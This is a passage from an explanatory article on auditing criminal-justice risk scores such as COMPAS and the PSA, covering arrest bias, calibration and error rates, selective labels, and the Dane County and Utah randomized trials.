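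Working out what a real person's score would have been with a different chance of arrest requires detailed assumptions about luck. A man in the heavily policed group with four offences and three arrests has a score of 11. If lowering his chance of arrest to 0.25 per offence would have prevented each of his arrests with probability one half, he would have 1.5 expected arrests and an expected score of 6.5. If each offence would instead have had a new 0.25 chance of arrest, regardless of which ones actually led to arrest, he would have one expected arrest and an expected score of 5. Data can't show which calculation is right, because nobody can be observed under both chances of arrest.

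The third idea is included-variable bias, which arises when an auditor controls for something that doesn't justify the decision and so hides a disparity. In 2018, Jung and co-authors proposed estimating each person's risk from all the available information, then comparing people with equal risk instead of equal records. If risk means the number of offences, the two people in the first table have equal risk, and comparing them reveals the 1.5-point gap that controlling for prior arrests would hide.

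However, the auditor has to estimate risk from a recorded outcome, usually rearrest. If policing stays the same and both people commit two more offences, the expected number of new arrests is 1 for the heavily policed person and 0.5 for the other. The heavily policed person seems twice as risky, so adjusting for risk would make the gap look justified instead of revealing it.

### Is a criminal record a fair reason for a higher score?

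The main argument for using criminal history is that it predicts future behaviour. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) recommends estimating risk as accurately as possible and treating equally risky people alike. It argues that leaving out predictive information can harm the people the omission is meant to protect. Women, for example, are less likely to commit a future violent crime than men with similar records, so a score that ignores gender can overstate women's risk.

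The example with frequent offenders supports part of this argument. Within each group, people with more prior arrests are more likely to have committed four offences. A tool that ignored prior arrests would give everyone the same score, which would be unfair to the people in both groups who had committed only one offence.

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* argues that reliable data exist on who gets arrested but not on who commits crimes, and says its authors know of no evidence that black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate. This argument seems too strong for violent crime, because victim surveys provide some evidence that doesn't depend on arrests. It is more persuasive for offences like drug possession, where there is usually no victim to survey.

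Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that police often arrest black and white people at different rates for the same offence, particularly minor drug use, and that a record may then predict different things in different groups. In the example, people with one prior arrest have committed an average of 2 offences if they are heavily policed and 2.9 if they aren't. A score that gives both groups the same number of points overstates the heavily policed group's conduct relative to the other's.

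Separate formulas for each group could correct this if the outcome were accurately measured. But separate formulas by race would make race an input, and American law treats explicit racial classifications by the government as presumptively suspect. An easier step is to use records that depend less on police discretion, such as convictions for violent offences. The PSA partly does this by counting convictions instead of prior arrests, although it also adds points for pending charges.

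Better data could show how much of the difference in records comes from policing. If all of it did, as in the first example, it would be hard to defend the extra 1.5 points as a response to the person's own conduct. But suppose part of the difference comes from offences people committed because discrimination had left them poor. Someone who wants the score only to predict harm may accept that these offences raise it, while someone who wants it to avoid passing on past injustice may not. More accurate estimates wouldn't resolve that disagreement, so an audit should report the direct effect and the effect through criminal history separately.

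### Mediation analysis with missing people

The analysis so far has not considered how people enter the data. Court files include only people with a current arrest. *Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Sample Selection Bias* (Khan, Sequeira and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem in liver transplantation. Patients referred to a clinic go through a long evaluation before a committee decides whether to put them on the waiting list, and many never finish the evaluation.

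The researchers wanted to know how a patient's socioeconomic position affects listing. They used private insurance as a stand-in for a higher position. The mediator was a social worker's review of things like family support, housing and transport. For a risk score, the corresponding sequences are:

insurance → social worker's review → listing

race → prior arrests → score

Completing the evaluation corresponds to the current arrest, because it determines who is in the data. Only 361 of the 497 patients in the main analysis had complete data, but the clinic knew the age, sex, race and neighbourhood deprivation of everyone referred to it, including those who dropped out.

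Khan and colleagues used this information to give each remaining patient a weight:

weight = Pr(completed) / Pr(completed | baseline details)

Suppose 60% of patients from poor neighbourhoods and 80% of those from rich ones complete the evaluation, and 70% of all patients do. A patient from a poor neighbourhood then gets a weight of 0.7 / 0.6 = 1.17, and one from a rich neighbourhood gets 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.88. The weighted sample has the same mix of neighbourhoods as all the patients referred.

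They report the effects as risk ratios, which multiply to give the total effect, apart from rounding.

| Effect of private insurance on listing | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| Through the social worker's review | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| Through all other paths | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Total | 1.39 | 1.39 |

The weights made almost no difference here, but they mattered in the study's simulation, where a recorded background factor affected the mediator, the outcome and who stayed in the sample. As selection became stronger, the unweighted estimate of the direct effect moved further from the true value, while the weighted estimate stayed correct. The estimate of the indirect effect was correct with or without weights, because the indirect effect didn't depend on the background factor in this simulation.

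Estimates of how the effect divides between paths are less reliable than the estimate of the total effect. Access to transport, for example, may depend on a patient's socioeconomic position and affect both the review and the listing decision. To isolate the path through the review, an analyst would have to imagine the same patient with good transport for one purpose and bad transport for the other. Statisticians call such a variable a recanting witness. Khan and colleagues had no transport data to examine the problem. Employment would cause the same problem in the risk-score example if losing a job also made people more likely to be arrested.

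The clinic had a list of everyone referred to it, but police have no list of everyone they could have arrested, so an auditor of risk scores can't calculate the weights from court files. The method's conditions also fail if the mediator itself affects who enters the data, as when an officer checks a man's name, sees earlier arrests and decides to arrest him again because of them. In that case, the weights wouldn't correct the estimate even if the auditor had a complete list of encounters with everyone's age, sex and neighbourhood.

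## Judging a score by rearrest: missing and distorted outcomes

Most published audits of risk scores follow people for a year or two to check whether the scores were right, rather than using a hypothetical change in anyone's race. The check is usually whether police arrested the people with high scores again. Arrest therefore determines both who is in the data and whose scores count as mistakes.

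### The 2016 dispute over COMPAS

ProPublica judged COMPAS by two error rates.

| | Calculated among | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate: share rated medium or high risk | People with no new arrest within two years | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: share rated low risk | People with a new arrest within two years | 28% | 48% |

Northpointe's researchers answered that a medium or high rating was right about equally often for both races. Anthony Flores and two co-authors tested a related property called calibration, which means that people with the same score have the same chance of rearrest whatever their race:

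Pr(rearrest | score = s, black) = Pr(rearrest | score = s, white), for every score s

COMPAS passed that test. ProPublica and its critics were both right about the data, because a calibrated score can have very different error rates in two groups. Suppose a tool rates 1,000 people in each group as high or low risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High scores | 500, of whom 300 have a new arrest (60%) | 250, of whom 150 have a new arrest (60%) |
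| Low scores | 500, of whom 100 have a new arrest (20%) | 750, of whom 150 have a new arrest (20%) |
| False positive rate | 200 / 600 = 33% | 100 / 700 = 14% |
| False negative rate | 100 / 400 = 25% | 150 / 300 = 50% |

The error rates differ because 40% of group A and 30% of group B have a new arrest. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova set out the relationship in 2017:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

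Here p is the share of the group with a new arrest, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of high scorers with a new arrest. If PPV is the same in both groups but p differs, the groups can't match on both error rates unless the tool's high scores are never wrong. Jon Kleinberg and co-authors proved a similar result for calibration.

Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that unequal error rates are a poor sign of discrimination, since even a perfect estimate of everyone's risk would produce them when risk is distributed differently in the two groups. They also think calibration offers little protection against discrimination. For example, a bank could score applicants by neighbourhood alone, ignoring their incomes. If black and white residents of each neighbourhood default equally often, the score is calibrated, but the bank can still use it to refuse creditworthy people in poor, mostly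 black areas.

ProPublica's data also contained a processing error that inflated the two-year rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). The error substantially affects the positive predictive value but hardly changes the false positive rate, because that rate is calculated only from people who were not rearrested.

### Who counts as a false positive

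In this dispute, a false positive is someone with a high score and no new arrest. Some of these people did reoffend, and their number depends on how often police arrest reoffenders. Suppose a tool scores two groups of 1,000 released people each. In each group, 400 people reoffend, and the tool flags 240 of them. It also flags 120 of the 600 who don't reoffend, so the true false positive rate is 20% in both groups. Police arrest 75% of reoffenders in one group and 25% in the other, whether or not the tool flagged them.

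| | Heavily policed group | Lightly policed group |
|---|---|---|
| People with no new arrest | 700 | 900 |
| Of these, flagged | 180 | 300 |
| Recorded false positive rate | 26% | 33% |
| Recorded false negative rate | 40% | 40% |
| Flagged people with a new arrest | 50% | 17% |

The false positive rate now makes the tool look harsher on the lightly policed group. "No new arrest" is a collider, since both policing and conduct affect it. Among people without a new arrest, a third of the lightly policed group have reoffended, compared with a seventh of the heavily policed group, and the tool is more likely to flag reoffenders.

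The score is also miscalibrated, because flagged people have a 50% chance of rearrest in one group and a 17% chance in the other. A developer who corrected this by lowering the scores of the lightly policed group would give different scores to people who behave the same way.

A judge's detention decisions also change the measured false positive rate, even when the tool stays the same. Suppose a judge had detained 100 of the flagged reoffenders in the heavily policed group, 75 of whom police would have arrested again if released. The false positive rate rises from 26% to 33% if the auditor counts detained people as having no new arrest, and falls to 23% if the auditor drops them from the data.

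Rearrest is therefore a distorted record of what released people did, and an auditor has no record of what detained people would have done.

### Hidden reoffending in the COMPAS data

In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) ask how the COMPAS results would change if some white defendants had reoffended without being arrested. They cite surveys in which white people are at least as likely as black people to use or sell drugs, although black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences.

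To keep the algebra simple, they assume that there are no false arrests and that the records catch every black reoffender. Let α be the share of white defendants who are hidden reoffenders. TN, FP, FN and TP are the shares who are true negatives, false positives, false negatives and true positives according to the arrest records. The true error rates must then lie within these limits:

(FP − α) / (FP + TN − α) ≤ true false positive rate ≤ FP / (FP + TN − α)

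FN / (FN + TP + α) ≤ true false negative rate ≤ (FN + α) / (FN + TP + α)

The limits come from two extreme cases, in which COMPAS flagged all of the hidden reoffenders or none. In ProPublica's data, 39% of white defendants and 51% of black defendants had a new arrest, so α = 0.12 would make the two groups' reoffending rates equal. Nearly a quarter of white reoffenders would then have escaped arrest. At that value of α, the formulas give white defendants a true false positive rate between 5% and 29% and a false negative rate between 37% and 60%. Black defendants have a false positive rate of 45% and a false negative rate of 28%, so neither gap can close.

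This is evidence against a popular view in the dispute that the error rates differ only because the groups reoffend at different rates. For most values that Fogliato and colleagues consider, the gaps in the true error rates are wider than the recorded ones. The two gaps can't both shrink, because the white false positive rate rises towards the black rate only if COMPAS flagged fewer than 23% of the hidden reoffenders, and the white false negative rate falls towards the black rate only if it flagged more than 52%.

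The finding that COMPAS is calibrated is fragile. A standard test shows no significant racial difference (p = 0.49), but 20 hidden reoffenders among roughly 2,450 white defendants would be enough to produce one in the contrived case where all 20 have a score of 8. If the hidden reoffenders at each score can't exceed a tenth of the recorded ones, it takes 30. The result of a test based on logistic regression is harder to overturn. That test could show a significant difference once 4% of white defendants are hidden reoffenders, and would be expected to show one at about 7%, however they are distributed.

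Hidden reoffending can also mask a real bias or account for an apparent one. Fogliato and colleagues used Pennsylvania sentencing data to build a score that seemed to overestimate white offenders' risk. If as few as 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest, the score could in fact be calibrated.

We can't tell from the records how close these worst cases are to the truth. But they show that an auditor needs separate evidence about who gets caught before treating calibration for rearrest as calibration for reoffending.

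### Are arrests for violence more reliable?

Because of this problem, many researchers who validate risk scores now test them against arrests for violent offences only. Police have less discretion over those arrests, and the racial mix of offenders that victims report roughly matches the mix in arrest records.

Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) checked this in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, using about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded from 2007 to 2016. Every incident had one victim and one offender, each recorded as black or white.

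| Offence | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested |
|---|---|---|
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| All five | 56% | 42% |

White offenders were more likely than black offenders to be arrested for every violent offence, while the pattern for drugs was the opposite. If this holds for people on release, the violent reoffenders who are not arrested are disproportionately black. A score calibrated for violent rearrest could then understate black defendants' violent reoffending relative to white defendants', while a score calibrated for drug arrests could overstate their drug offending. An outcome such as "any new arrest" combines errors in both directions, which may not cancel out.

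Much of the gap comes from where people live. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Memphis accounted for half of Tennessee's incidents with black offenders but only 5% of those with white offenders. Within each area, police arrested black and white offenders at similar rates. The overall gap of 14 points may therefore be far too large to use in an audit of a single county, though it matters for a score that several states share.

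Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations for the low arrest rates in places with more black offenders. Police may put less effort into crimes with black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't include how much people cooperated with police. They also cover only incidents known to police, and nearly all Hispanic people in them are counted as white.

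The chance of arrest varies even more by type of offence than by race. Police arrested about a quarter of the offenders in reported rapes but about half of those in simple assaults. A score trained on arrests would therefore underestimate the risk from sex offenders of any race.

### Outcomes for people who stayed in jail

Selective labels are a separate problem because better policing data wouldn't solve them. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether judges release harmless black and white defendants equally often. He can identify harmless defendants only among those who were released, so the release rate he calculates will be 100% for both groups, even if judges treat them differently.

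Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that this comparison always gives a gap of zero. They also show that for two other fairness measures, a zero gap among people with known outcomes doesn't imply a zero gap overall. Filling in the missing outcomes with a model's predictions introduces another error. For the difference between two groups' average outcomes:

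estimated gap = true gap + (r₁ × e₁ − r₀ × e₀)

Here r is the share of each group with missing outcomes, and e is the model's average error for those people. If judges detain 30% of black defendants and 20% of white defendants, and the model overstates detained people's risk by ten points in both groups, the estimated racial gap is off by one point because a larger share of black defendants have missing outcomes.

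Amanda Coston and co-authors proposed judging a score by what would happen if the decision-maker didn't intervene. Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, developed a way to build scores that meet this standard, called counterfactual equalized odds. Let S be 1 if the tool flags a person, and let Y(0) be 1 if the person would have a new arrest if released. The standard requires:

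Pr(S = 1 | Y(0) = y, black) = Pr(S = 1 | Y(0) = y, white), for y = 0 and y = 1

ProPublica's error rates use the recorded outcome in place of Y(0). Mishler and colleagues show why this matters with an example about school tutors. Before the tool is introduced, 60% of minority students who would fail without a tutor get one, compared with 40% of majority students who would fail without one. In both groups, the tool flags 80% of students who fail and 10% of those who pass, so its error rates based on recorded outcomes are equal.

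Suppose tutoring always works. Most of the minority students who needed help then pass, and they look the same in the records as students who never needed it. If the tool can't distinguish them either, it flags only 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 10% = 38% of the minority students who need a tutor, and 52% of the majority students who do. If tutoring works half the time, the figures are 59% and 66%.

Detention nearly always prevents rearrest, because people in jail have few chances to get arrested. An audit that counts detained people as successes will therefore make the same kind of mistake. The consequences differ, though, because failing to identify a student who needs a tutor hurts the student, while failing to identify a risky defendant gets him released.

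Calculating the counterfactual rates requires information about Y(0) for people who were detained, which Mishler and colleagues infer from recorded details. Their method works if those details explain why some people were detained and others released, which is doubtful when a judge heard something at the hearing that nobody wrote down.

### Learning from lenient judges

New York City assigns judges to bail hearings by rotation, so within a court and period, chance largely determines whether a defendant faces a strict or lenient judge. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) used this near-random assignment to estimate what detained people would have done if released. Their data cover 595,186 cases and 268 judges from November 2008 to November 2013.

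If a judge released every defendant, no outcomes would be missing. Because her defendants are a random sample, the share who missed court or had a new arrest would be the average risk of all defendants. No judge releases everyone, but some release 85% or more. For each race, Arnold and colleagues plot the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge releases against that judge's release rate, then extend the curve to a release rate of 100%.

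They estimate that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of black defendants would miss court or have a new arrest if released. They then built a machine-learning tool that doesn't use race and had it recommend releasing 73% of defendants, as the city's judges did. The same extrapolation shows how often a person would both get a release recommendation and go on to misconduct, which is 22.6% for white defendants and 21.3% for black defendants. Dividing by the average risks gives the recommended release rates for people who would commit misconduct:

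white: 22.6 / 34.6 = 65%

black: 21.3 / 43.6 = 49%

For people who wouldn't commit misconduct, the published figures imply rates of about 85% and 83%. The main result is the average of the two differences, with weights of about 39% and 61%. The tool recommends release 7.9 percentage points more often for white defendants than for black defendants with the same potential for misconduct, which is 76% of the raw gap of 10.4 points. A simpler tool inspired by the PSA has a gap of 6.7 points.

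About four fifths of the 7.9-point gap comes from defendants who would commit misconduct. Among them, the tool is much more lenient towards white people than black people. The two-point difference among the other defendants isn't statistically distinguishable from zero, so an audit that looked only at that group could have missed the disparity.

Arnold and colleagues call the 7.9 points algorithmic discrimination, but none of it is a direct effect of race, since race isn't an input. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) traces such gaps to the inputs. For a linear score, each input contributes its weight multiplied by the racial difference in that input among people with the same misconduct potential. If black defendants are ten percentage points more likely to have a prior felony conviction than comparable white defendants, and a conviction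 adds 0.1 to the predicted risk, that input adds one percentage point to the gap.

Using only released defendants gives a gap 1.2 points lower than the corrected estimate, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. In the 2024 study, correcting a conventional score for selection reduced its mean squared error by about 12.5% but hardly changed the racial gap. Selective labels were therefore a minor problem for measuring this kind of disparity in New York. They could be a bigger problem in a county that releases far fewer people, which would also have no lenient judges whose cases could be used to estimate the missing outcomes.

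The extrapolation seems fairly robust. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), a longer working paper with the same title as the 2021 article, reports a gap of 8.6 points with a straight line and 8.0 with a quadratic curve. A larger concern is that the method replaces missing arrests but doesn't correct distorted ones. If police are quicker to arrest black defendants after release, some black defendants will count as risky even though they behave like white defendants who don't. Comparing people with equal "misconduct potential" would then tend to understate the gap between people who behave alike.

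The same design can measure the disparate impact of judges' release decisions. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) found that this impact, rather than differences in misconduct risk, accounted for two thirds of the difference in release rates between white and black defendants in New York.

### Principal fairness

Counterfactual equalized odds considers only what people would do if released. Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, also consider what they would do if detained. Their definition of a fair decision is that race should make no difference among people whose outcomes would respond to the decision in the same way. Let J be 1 if the judge detains a person, and let Y(1) and Y(0) be 1 if the person would commit a new crime when detained and when released. Principal fairness requires:

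Pr(J = 1 | Y(1), Y(0), race) = Pr(J = 1 | Y(1), Y(0))

The two potential outcomes define four principal strata. These differ from the strata in earlier sections, which depended on how an officer would respond to race. Imai and Jiang give an example with 500 people in each of two groups.

| Stratum | New crime if detained? | New crime if released? | Group A: detained / total | Group B: detained / total | Detention rate in both |
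|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Yes | Yes | 120 / 150 | 80 / 100 | 80% |
| Preventable | No | Yes | 70 / 140 | 80 / 160 | 50% |
| Backlash | Yes | No | 30 / 60 | 20 / 40 | 50% |
| Safe | No | No | 30 / 150 | 40 / 200 | 20% |

The decisions satisfy principal fairness because the detention rate in every row is the same for both groups. But an auditor who has only the recorded outcomes would see this:

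| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Detained, among people who committed a new crime | 150 / 250 = 60% | 100 / 200 = 50% |
| Detained, among people who didn't | 100 / 250 = 40% | 120 / 300 = 40% |
| New crime, among detained people | 150 / 250 = 60% | 100 / 220 = 45% |

The false positive rates in the middle row match, but the rates in the first row don't, so the decisions fail error-rate parity. They fail because group A has more people in the dangerous stratum, which the judge detains most often. The decisions fail counterfactual equalized odds for the same reason. That criterion combines the dangerous and preventable strata, since people in both would commit a crime if released, and the combined detention rates are 190/290 = 66% in group A and 160/260 = 62% in group B.

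If nobody could commit a crime in jail, the dangerous and backlash strata would be empty, and principal fairness would be the same as counterfactual equalized odds. This assumption is close to true for many offences, so the two standards will often give the same result for bail decisions. They differ more for decisions like loans, which can change the outcome in either direction.

Nobody can sort all defendants into the four strata, because each person is either detained or released, and only the outcome under that decision is seen. If detention never causes crime, the backlash stratum is empty, so a detained defendant who commits a new crime must be dangerous and a released defendant who doesn't must be safe. But a detained defendant with no new crime could still be preventable or safe, and a released defendant with a new crime could be dangerous or preventable. Researchers can still estimate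 each stratum's size and detention rate if release is as good as random among people with the same recorded details.

Principal fairness doesn't require imagining a change of race, but Imai and Jiang point out that a rule can use race directly, which other definitions forbid, and still satisfy it. In practice the strata depend on arrests, since a crime that police never discover doesn't count. A man could be "safe" in a lightly policed neighbourhood and "preventable" in a heavily policed one without behaving any differently.

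### Which measures survive selection?

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, asked when a fairness result from a selected sample also holds for the whole population. They consider the best possible risk estimates, given race and the other recorded details. The answer depends on what drives selection:

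- If selection depends only on race or only on the recorded details, the estimates remain calibrated for everyone.
- If it depends only on the outcome, people with the same score still have equal risk across races, but the score no longer gives the right number.
- If it depends on the outcome together with race or the recorded details, even equal risk at the same score isn't guaranteed.

Suppose 20% of both black and white people with a certain score would have a new arrest. If a sample included everyone with a new arrest but only half of the others, its rearrest rate would be 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 33% for both groups. If it left out half of the white people without a new arrest but included everyone else, the rate would be 33% for white people and 20% for black people, and selection would account for the entire difference.

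Equal error rates are much less likely to hold in the whole population. Pfohl and colleagues find that the best estimates guarantee them only if recorded characteristics do not differ by race among people with the same outcome, and neither selection nor the tool depends on race. Those conditions seem implausible for bail. Calibration is more likely to hold, but only if judges base release decisions on the information in the file.

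Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) try to draw conclusions without knowing the missing outcomes. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, they ask whether a county could replace its tool with one that is at least as accurate for each group and no less fair. They measure accuracy by the share of correct classifications and fairness by how close the groups' flag rates are. Their question is similar to asking whether there is a less discriminatory alternative in disparate impact law.

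Liu and colleagues' method considers every possible set of missing outcomes. If the existing tool falls short under all of them, they can construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the detained people would have done. If release depends only on recorded details, they can estimate the whole trade-off between accuracy and fairness, with confidence sets. They haven't yet applied the method to real data. Their fairness measure makes the problem easier because it uses flag rates, which don't depend on outcomes. An auditor who cared about false positive rates would need to assume that release depends only on recorded details.

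### What official validation studies measure

Some states require agencies to test their scores. Section 1320.35 of the California Penal Code, which Nguyen and colleagues cite as an example of a law concerned with group fairness, requires agencies that use a pretrial tool to validate it at least every three years. Agencies must measure how accurately the tool predicts missed court dates and new offences if people are released, as well as any disparate effect or bias by gender, race or ethnicity.

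The law refers to new offences, but a validation study has to rely on arrests, charges or convictions, and only for people whom police arrested, staff scored and a judge released. Such a study can usefully test whether the score predicts recorded failures among released people of each race. It can't show whether the score is accurate for the people judges keep in jail, or whether black and white people with the same score behave the same way.

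Results also depend on the stage of the criminal process. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing tested a score on people already sentenced and reported that it appeared to overestimate risk for white offenders. A pretrial tool is used on a different population, which includes people whose cases will end without a conviction.

Validation studies often report the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen person with a new arrest has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without one. For COMPAS, it is about 0.69 for both black and white defendants. According to the 2020 analysis by Fogliato and colleagues, if 5% of white defendants reoffended without being arrested again, the AUC for actual reoffending in that group could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76.

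Equal AUCs would be weak evidence of equal treatment even if the arrest records were perfect, because the AUC depends only on how a score ranks people within each race. If a tool added ten points to every black defendant's score, the ranking of black defendants and their AUC would stay the same. The tool could therefore rank people equally well in both groups while penalizing every black defendant for race. A calibration test would detect that penalty if the original score was calibrated, so a validation study that reports only AUCs leaves out the more relevant result.

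## Measuring what a tool does to defendants when it also affects arrests

A score can predict rearrest equally well in every racial group and still change nothing, because judges are free to ignore it. To measure a tool's effect on defendants, researchers have to compare decisions made with it and without it. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that this should be the normal way to evaluate such systems. They also explain that before-and-after figures are a poor substitute because risk scores are often introduced together with other reforms, so researchers can't tell which change reduced the jail population.

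A risk score shown after an arrest can't have changed who was arrested. A county that randomly chooses which cases get a score can therefore measure the score's effect on arrested people of each race and compare the effects.

The result still depends on policing. In the invented county, half of the 200 arrested black people and none of the 100 arrested white people faced minor charges. Suppose a score leads the judge to release 20 more of every 100 people with minor charges and makes no difference in serious cases. Detention falls by ten percentage points for black defendants and not at all for white defendants, although the score has the same effect on anyone with the same charge. If police also arrested white people for minor offences, so that half of the white defendants faced minor charges, the racial difference in the score's effect would disappear. The trial's estimate is correct for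 the people in that jail, but it may not hold in a county where police make different arrests.

### The Dane County trial by race

The Dane County trial of the PSA ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and nobody else knew which number came next, so prosecutors couldn't arrange for a case to get an even number. The printout for even-numbered cases also contained a recommendation, which a local formula derived from the scores and other facts such as the charge. Imai and colleagues analysed the first year of cases and followed each for 12 months.

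The published counts give the share of people in each group whom the judge asked for cash. The differences in the last column come from the unrounded shares.

| | People | Cash bond without the PSA | Cash bond with the PSA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white men | 734 | 28.7% | 29.9% | +1.2 points |
| White men | 757 | 24.1% | 26.6% | +2.4 points |
| Non-white women | 154 | 21.0% | 8.2% | −12.8 points |
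| White women | 246 | 20.9% | 20.6% | −0.3 points |

Among men, the PSA's effect was 1.2 points smaller for non-white defendants, with a 95% confidence interval of about −10 to +8 points. The racial gap without the PSA was only 4.5 points, so the data are compatible with the PSA closing the gap or more than doubling it. "Little effect on racial differences" is a fair summary of the estimate, but the trial's first year provided too little data to establish that the true effect is small.

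The largest change in the table is among non-white women. It rests on 23 cash bonds, and Imai and colleagues considered the female groups too small to analyse separately by race. The change may well be due to chance, but it is worth rechecking when the full data are available.

The PSA printout made no clear difference to what defendants did afterwards. With the printout, 29.7% missed a court date, compared with 29.3% without it. The rates were 27.3% and 28.0% for a new crime, and 6.3% and 5.2% for a new violent crime. There was weak evidence of more violent crime among women whose cases included the printout.

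### Comparing people with the same response to bail

Average effects can hide a change in who gets harsh decisions. Imai and colleagues therefore also tested principal fairness, which requires that decisions not depend on race among people whose conduct would respond to the decision in the same way. Because the judge had three options, they grouped defendants by the smallest bond that would prevent the outcome. For missed court dates, they estimated that 67% of defendants would appear if released on a signature, 6% needed a small cash bond, 7% needed a large one and 20% would miss court whichever option the judge chose.

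Within each of these groups, call the racial gap in the chance of a cash bond Δ(1) when the judge has the PSA and Δ(0) when he doesn't. The PSA's effect on fairness is:

Δ(1) − Δ(0)

Among men, the change in the racial gap wasn't statistically significant for any group or outcome. The gap between men and women grew, mainly because the judge became harsher on men at risk of violent crime and more lenient with women at every level of risk. A change of zero doesn't show that the judge was fair, because Δ(0), the gap without the tool, could be large.

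Random assignment also protects this analysis less than it protects the simple comparison. To sort people into the four groups, a researcher has to know how they would have behaved under bonds the judge didn't choose. Imai and colleagues had to assume that the file contained everything that influenced both the judge's choice and the defendant's conduct. They knew it didn't, because it lacked the officer's sworn account and anything a lawyer had said. They repeated the analysis assuming correlations of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3 between the hidden influences on the judge's choice and those on the defendant's conduct. The results mostly held, though those for women became very uncertain.

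They also assume that a larger bond never makes a person more likely to offend, but concede that this could be false if raising the money causes enough hardship.

### The judge, the score, or both

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) used a slightly updated version of the same data to ask whether the PSA made the judge's decisions more accurate. They counted two kinds of error. A false positive is a cash bond for someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, and a false negative is a signature bond for someone who then gets into trouble.

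Random assignment lets a researcher measure how much the PSA changes the number of false positives, meaning unnecessary cash bonds. The number itself remains unknown under selective labels, because nobody knows how people with cash bonds would have behaved on a signature bond. Suppose 70 of every 100 defendants would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Without the PSA, the judge gives signature bonds to 55 of them, and with it to 58. The researcher can count the 55 and the 58, because those people were released and stayed out of trouble. Unnecessary cash bonds must therefore have fallen from 15 to 12. If 80 defendants would stay out of trouble instead of 70, unnecessary cash bonds would have fallen from 25 to 22, which is also a drop of three.

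The PSA made no significant difference to either kind of error, for white or non-white defendants. This result doesn't depend on the assumption about hidden influences on the judge, so it is more secure than the principal-fairness results.

A county might also let the formula decide. No case in the trial was decided that way, but the researchers knew what the formula recommended for every defendant, so they worked out the best and worst results it could have produced. It recommended cash bonds in 36.5% of the cases without a printout, whereas the judge required them in 25.2%. Following the formula would have led to more unnecessary cash bonds, especially for non-white defendants. For white defendants, the increase wasn't statistically significant when the outcome was a missed court date or a new crime. That isn't enough to conclude that the formula treats the races differently, because an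 effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when the two effects are similar.

Which system is better depends on how much an unnecessary cash bond matters:

total cost = false negatives + ℓ × false positives

ℓ is the cost of an unnecessary cash bond relative to the cost of a false negative. The data favour the judge over the formula if ℓ is at least 1.63 for missed court dates, or at least 0.35 for violent crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no value of ℓ between 0.01 and 100 at which the data clearly favoured the formula.

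They also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It also would have imposed more unnecessary cash bonds than the judge in every racial group. The model was given none of the officer's account, and much stronger models now exist, so the test provides little evidence about what a current system could do with a whole case file.

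### When half the cases come with a score

One judge handled every case in the study and had a printout for about half of them. In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) argue that this could distort the result, because a judge who wants to be consistent may pay little attention to information he has only half the time.

Suppose a judge who disagrees with the recommendation follows it 20% of the time, plus 0.4 percentage points for each percent of his cases that come with one. If recommendations call for cash ten points more often than he would, the effects are:

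printouts in half of cases: (20% + 0.4 × 50%) × 10 points = 4 points

printouts in all cases: (20% + 0.4 × 100%) × 10 points = 6 points

The trial would measure an effect of four points, but the county would get six if it adopted the score for everyone. A trial in half the cases can also overestimate the effect, if a judge starts to disregard warnings after seeing too many of them.

Imai and colleagues tested whether the printout in one case affected decisions in later cases, and found no sign that it did. Raji and Liu reply that the test shuffled the order of the cases but kept the share of cases with a printout fixed, so it couldn't detect whether decisions depended on that share.

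In simulations based on the trial's data, Raji and Liu replaced the real judge with simulated judges who respond in this way. Changing how the printouts were divided among judges changed the estimated effect by up to ten times for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. The simulations can't show that the real judge behaved this way, but if judges do, a racial difference in a tool's effect could partly be a product of the trial's design. Raji and Liu suggest giving some judges the score in every case and others in none, which requires a county with enough judges.

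### The Utah trial

A second trial of the PSA took place in four Utah counties. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 first arrests from that trial, 55% of which were of non-white people. The trial randomised defendants instead of cases, so if a judge received the PSA for a defendant's first arrest, judges also received it for any later arrest of that defendant.

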